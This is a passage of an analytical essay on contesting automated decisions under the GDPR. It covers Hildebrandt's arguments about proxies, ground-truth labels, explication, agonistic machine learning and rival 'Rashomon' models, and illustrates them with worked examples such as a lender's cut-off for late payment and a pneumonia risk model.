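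Moerel and Storm focus more on the individual decision than Hildebrandt does, and they are stricter about what can justify it. They argue that the GDPR requires controllers to show that the correlations they use are meaningful and unbiased. They doubt, for example, that an employer could justify favouring applicants who use Firefox, even if those applicants did better at work. By that standard the shop would have to defend its use of the time of day, whereas Hildebrandt accepts that freedom of contract may be a sufficient defence. Their reading would give the midnight customer much more to contest, but it rests on general principles such as fairness and accuracy, and no article of the GDPR expressly bans the use of trivial correlations.

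### What is left to contest when a company owes no reasons

Sarra asks what a person could still complain about if a company had a legal ground for its automated decision, gave her all the required information and corrected every mistake in her data. Sarra finds an answer in Roman law, where the *contestatio* fixed the terms of a dispute before a judge decided it. On this view, contesting is a reasoned defence, so the company has to hear the person, consider her evidence and arrange an impartial decision. This gives the midnight customer a procedure, provided the shop can find someone impartial, but that reviewer still needs a standard by which to judge her complaint.

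Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases about automated decisions. In the 120 that had ended, claimants with at least partial access to evidence won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 out of 109 cases, compared with 1 out of 11 for those without access. These figures probably exaggerate the value of evidence. Stewart coded the cases alone, and in borderline cases counted access as partial if claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with a strong case are more likely to manage. Stewart also attributes much of the gap to which disputes reach court. In six cases against online platforms, which are more relevant here, the claimants had full access to the evidence but lost every time because a US statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability.

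Freiesleben and colleagues suggest holding companies to their own standards instead. In their model, a shop offers credit to a customer with features *x* if the probability *p(x)* that she will pay exceeds a threshold *τ*. Suppose the shop sets *τ* at 95 per cent. On the invented figures used earlier, 94 per cent of midnight customers pay, so the shop narrowly refuses a midnight customer. She could contest the refusal by showing that the shop recorded her data wrongly, or that equally good models give different predictions for her. She could also produce evidence that the model did not use, such as years of invoices paid on time elsewhere. A shop that wants customers who pay would then have its own reason to reverse the refusal, even if no law required it to.

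This is a practical answer, since most such disputes never reach a court. But it depends on the shop caring about individual mistakes, and a shop that turns away 94 good customers to avoid 6 bad ones already accepts many of them. The proposal also leaves the threshold unchallenged. Hildebrandt wants to go further and let people dispute the relevance of the data, including the shop's use of the time of day as a sign of non-payment, even when the refusal is lawful.

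## Challenging the choices behind the data: proxies, explication and rival models

Before any software ran, people at the shop chose which past orders it would learn from and how late an invoice had to be to count as unpaid. The midnight customer has to look at decisions like these to dispute whether the hour of an order matters. The second half of Hildebrandt's *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2023) is about such choices and how the people they affect could challenge them.

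### Deciding what counts before counting

Hildebrandt starts from the *Methodenstreit*, a nineteenth-century dispute over whether the study of society needs the methods of the natural sciences. One side hoped to find universal laws of social life, like those of physics. Opponents such as the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and the sociologist Max Weber held that such laws leave out the meanings of human actions. The German terms for the two aims are *Erklären*, to explain something by causes or logic, and *Verstehen*, to understand what it means. A shop can explain a customer's missed payment by pointing out that missed payments usually follow a drop in the customer's bank balance. To understand it, the shop may have to learn that she is withholding the money because the parcel arrived broken.

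In Hildebrandt's account, the measurers later took over much of economics and psychology, and machine learning continues their work because it needs behaviour in countable units. She thinks this leads people to treat a measurement as more real than what it was meant to measure. For example, a lender records late payments because it wants to know who is unable to repay, but its staff soon treat the recorded lateness as the hard fact and "inability to repay" as a vague name for it. This very compressed history is unfair to some of the measurers, because psychologists have worried since the 1950s about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, a problem they call construct validity.

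She then draws on the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law, who wrote in 2005 about "qualculation", the idea that people must qualify things before they can calculate with them. Anyone who wants to count the cups in a building must first decide what counts as a cup. Whether to include a small glass that people drink espresso from, or a mug that they use only for soup, depends on why one is counting. If a researcher sends assistants to do the counting, they may apply the definition in their own way, and the total will look equally precise whatever they included.

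### Seventy borrowers and two labels

The same thing happens with loans, where the choice is harder to see. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers (all figures here are invented). Of these, 120 were at least 30 days late with a payment, and 50 of those were at least 90 days late. The lender wants software that recognises people who are unable to repay, so it has to choose how many days late counts as unable to repay. A cut-off of 30 days instead of 90 adds 70 people to that group, although nothing about them has changed.

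The accuracy of the software cannot show which cut-off is right:

| Model | Accuracy on the 90-day label | Accuracy on the 30-day label |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the 50 | 100% | 93% |
| Flags the 120 | 93% | 100% |
| Flags nobody | 95% | 88% |

Each of the first two models makes no errors when scored against its own label, and the two are equally wrong when scored against each other's. On the 90-day label, even a useless model that flags nobody scores better than the model that flags 120 people.

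To choose sensibly, the lender would have to find out what happened to the 70. Some may have lost their jobs, while others changed banks and forgot a standing order. Some of the 880 who were never 30 days late may have kept up only by borrowing elsewhere, which neither label shows. The choice also depends on the lender's purpose, since a cut-off that helps it plan its cash flow may be a poor guide to whether a loan would ruin an applicant. According to Hildebrandt, developers usually choose proxies because the data are available, cheap and easy to calculate with. She argues that how reliable a system is, and so what people can contest, depends on whether the proxy can stand in for the problem.

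### Labels and ground truth

In supervised learning, software learns from examples that people have labelled with the supposedly right answer. Developers then measure the software's accuracy against these labels, which are called the "ground truth". Hildebrandt points out that researchers choose the categories and often hire other people to apply them. These workers may be tired or underpaid, and may not know what the researchers had in mind.

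Relying on experts does not remove the problem, because radiologists disagree with one another about X-rays, and the same radiologist may label similar images inconsistently. Developers can remove these differences from the data, for instance by majority vote. If two out of three radiologists see pneumonia, the label becomes "pneumonia" and the third opinion is lost. Hildebrandt thinks such disagreement may be the key to the real problem, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis would want to know about it.

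Some systems stack one proxy on another, which *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) calls "proxy hopping". The paper describes a system that infers emotions from a device's motion sensor. The sensor data stand in for a type of movement, such as walking, and the movement then stands in for an emotion that participants reported in a questionnaire. Each hop needs its own ground truth, so a person could challenge the result at either hop.

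The data can also reveal the outcome a system is meant to predict. Hildebrandt cites work by Medvedeva and colleagues on software that supposedly predicts court rulings. The software learned from texts that contained information about the outcome, so it was identifying rulings that judges had already made.

### Why a model rated asthma as low risk

Hildebrandt's main example in 2019 was a model meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. It was accurate on the data, but it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk, when they are signs of high risk.

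Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a 1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. The records correctly showed who had died after the care they received, but doctors needed to know who would die if sent home.

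The researchers decided not to use their neural networks, although these were the most accurate models. They could have fixed the asthma error, but they could not tell what other errors the networks contained. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It again rated asthma as low risk, but an expert could simply edit that part. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with.

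The case supports Hildebrandt's point that accuracy on the data does not guarantee a model is right about the world. But she tells it as if doctors had immediately spotted all three errors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, researchers found the errors about chest pain and heart disease only through the later readable model. In her 2023 article, Hildebrandt wants people to study a system's research design instead of its inner workings, but here the inner workings led researchers to the flaw in the design. Her earlier position fits the case better, because she noted in 2019 that a deep learning system would probably have hidden the indicators.

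Whether the model needed repair depended on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under normal care. Hildebrandt makes a similar point by citing a 1991 rule from the medical informatics researcher Van der Lei that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected.

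### Language models

Hildebrandt extends the argument to language models. She finds it farcical to assume that a model trained on the whole internet has all the world's knowledge, because text on the internet is only a proxy for the world and lacks any understanding or experience.

Hildebrandt's remark about understanding has become much harder to defend since she finished revising the article in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models have become much more capable since. Whether such systems experience anything is a separate question, but it is hard to argue that they lack understanding of mathematics in any sense that limits what they can do with it.

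The claim about proxies does not depend on that remark. Software can check a mathematical proof against rules that mathematicians accept, but there is no such check for whether the 70 borrowers were able to repay. A far more capable model trained on the 30-day label would predict 30-day lateness better, but its developers would still count all 70 as unable to repay.

### Explication

Hildebrandt's remedy is explication, a term she takes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who built on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink. A thin description records that the muscles around an eye contracted quickly, while a thick description conveys what the movement meant, for example that the person was flirting, sharing a secret or mocking someone else's wink. Geertz thought anthropologists should explicate a culture in this way instead of looking for the rules that govern it.

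She has two uses for the idea. The first is to tell people how the proxies used to judge them were chosen. A lender might tell an applicant that it counts 30 days' lateness as inability to repay because its finance department needs early warnings, and that nobody checked how many late payers later paid in full. That would give the applicant something to contest even if her file is accurate. Hildebrandt thinks the GDPR's "meaningful information" should include this kind of explanation. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling was about how a company had used a customer's own data, so it is unclear whether an applicant could insist on getting one.

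The other use is to treat a model's errors as cases for human inquiry. She relies on an experiment by Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022), in *The Thick Machine*. They collected 175,000 comments from Danish Facebook pages, each by someone who had also reacted to the post with an emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry"), and trained a neural network to predict the emoji from the comment. Each emoji was equally common in the data, so random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time. The network was right 51 per cent of the time. Trained ethnographers from the lab played against it on an arcade machine and were right 52 per cent of the time, though with only 188 guesses that figure could easily be seven points off.

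Munk and colleagues then compared five random comments that the network got right with five it got wrong. The successes were obvious, such as an angry reaction to a burglary at a club. In one failure, someone answered a question about autumn leaves by saying they would definitely run through the pile. The network predicted "love", but the writer had chosen "haha", perhaps out of embarrassment at sounding childish. All five failures were "haha" reactions, which people also use for sarcasm and bitterness. The researchers concluded that failures can point an ethnographer to situations that need interpretation. Madsen, Munk and Søltoft developed the idea in *Friction by Machine* (2023), which proposes using machine learning to slow down reasoning when data patterns clash with what people believe.

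Ten comments are weak evidence that errors mark ambiguity, since nobody rated the ambiguity of a larger sample without knowing the network's answer. Munk and colleagues also accept that a better classifier might have got some of the failures right. The network ignored word order, so a failure may reflect the network more than the comment. The method also does little to narrow down what someone has to interpret, because the network misclassified 49 per cent of the 35,000 comments set aside for testing, or about 17,000.

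Hildebrandt suggests treating outliers in fraud detection similarly, as cases to investigate in depth and not as suspects. For example, a benefits office's software might flag an address because eleven claimants live there, and an official who looks into it may discover a women's shelter. But Munk and colleagues could see where their network failed because they knew which emoji each writer had clicked, whereas a fraud office does not know which flags are wrong until it has investigated them. Even an open-minded inquiry may also feel much like an accusation to the claimants, especially if the office stops their payments in the meantime.

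### Agonistic machine learning

Agonistic machine learning is meant to give people a say in the design, as well as the grounds for objection that explication provides. In her 2019 article, Hildebrandt demands that companies and governments that use machine learning to make decisions try out other ways of turning the same person or event into data and modelling it, and enable others to do the same. She bases this on the view that human beings are incomputable, so any computation of a person is one of several possible ones. The proposal does not need such a strong premise, because a lender can compute the same person in two defensible ways, as the case of the 70 borrowers shows.

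The word "agonistic" comes from a theory of democracy in which continuing disagreement is productive. Hildebrandt would have used "adversarial", but security researchers were already using "adversarial machine learning" for something else.

Her account of what people should argue about follows a textbook definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns if its performance at a task T, as measured by P, improves with experience E. For a program that learns checkers, the task is playing the game, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is practice against itself. Few people would object to any of these. In the web shop, someone has to choose all three, and the choice of measure alone can reverse the result. In the earlier example, 94 of every 100 midnight customers pay. If the shop counts only unpaid invoices, it does best to refuse all 100, but if it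 counts correct decisions, it does best to accept them all, because it will be right 94 times instead of 6.

Hildebrandt asks whether a particular bias makes sense, and she wants the people who will live with the consequences to help answer that question. She does not think developers can avoid it by removing bias, because Mitchell showed that a program with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying cases it has not seen.

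She also borrows a proposal from the social scientists Hofman, Sharma and Watts that researchers preregister any study meant to confirm a hypothesis. A lender would publish its cut-off, data and performance measure before seeing the results, so it could not try six cut-offs and report only the one that made its software look most accurate. Outsiders could also see that someone had chosen the 30-day cut-off, though preregistration would not show that it was the right one.

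### Rival models in recent research

Since 2019, computer scientists have studied rival models extensively, mostly under the name "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin *ε* of a reference model's. Such models can still disagree about individuals. If two models each misjudge 60 of 1,000 applicants, they may misjudge the same 60 people, or they may misjudge two separate groups of 60 and so disagree about 120 people.

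Freiesleben and colleagues would let an applicant use this disagreement as evidence. If half of the equally good models would have accepted her, the lender cannot claim that accuracy required her rejection. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found the disagreement strongest near the line between acceptance and refusal, and disproportionately common for people from minority groups.

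Researchers differ on how to respond to disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity* tries to reduce it, even with some loss of accuracy, which would spare people arbitrary decisions but also deprive them of evidence. Others use the variety, for example by searching among the models for less discriminatory ones, a goal that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, comes closest to Hildebrandt's idea of explication. It found that referring unstable cases to human reviewers eliminated measurable disagreement in the remaining cases.

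This covers only part of what Hildebrandt asks for, because the models in a Rashomon set share the same labels and the same measure of error. Models trained on the 30-day label could give different predictions for many applicants, but they would all rest on the assumption that being 30 days late amounts to inability to repay. Challenging that assumption requires a model trained on a different label, and the lender has little reason to train one unless an outsider asks.

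### Who would do the contesting

Probably too few outsiders would ask. Hoepman argues that motivated experts are scarce, and that the data and the model may be so large that only the company has the computing resources to check them. Even people who can find the flaw may lack the power to do anything about it. He compares a single person wronged by a large organisation to an itch that the organisation can easily scratch. He therefore calls for independent platforms where people can verify decisions, and for experts with an incentive to help. Language models may by now ease the shortage of expertise, since an applicant can ask one to look for weak points in a lender's answer. But they do not give her access to the lender's data or any power over the lender.

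Vedder describes a further obstacle, which is that people grouped by software don't know they belong together. He imagines software finding an unusually high risk of a fatal disease among people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. Mary owns both but may be healthy, and she would no longer count as high risk if she sold the car. Often only those who created such a group, or received the results, can recognise it, so its members are unlikely to organise. Vedder would give the task to authorities with a broad membership, including companies, campaign groups, ethicists and lawyers.

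Hildebrandt's own answer is Article 80 of the GDPR. It lets people who know they have a case mandate a non-profit organisation, which can supply the time and skill they lack. Under the article's second paragraph, which she does not discuss, member states may let organisations act without a mandate. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 (C-319/20) that German law could allow a consumer federation to sue Meta in this way. That helps with Vedder's scattered groups, provided an organisation finds out about the profile. But the organisation must allege a breach of the GDPR. A questionable cut-off is not obviously a breach, so the organisation would have to argue that the label makes the processing unfair or inaccurate. Article 80 also gives nobody a say when a company chooses its labels.

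Contestable AI is less developed in practice than in theory. *Envisioning contestability loops* presents agonistic ideas as an infographic for public bodies that use AI, and notes that researchers have evaluated little of the work on contestable AI with practitioners. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws on its authors' experience in projects that included AI for the German police. It argues that, besides technical features for contesting decisions, people need to know how to contest them and organisations need a culture that allows it.

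The staff time needed to handle challenges depends on what people contest. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and rival models disagree about 5 per cent of them. If a human review takes two hours, reviewing those 5,000 cases would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. A bank might accept that for mortgages, but the web shop would be unlikely to accept it for invoices of forty euros. A dispute over the 30-day cut-off would take longer than any single review, but the lender would need to have it only once for all its borrowers, unless it later changed the label or its purpose.
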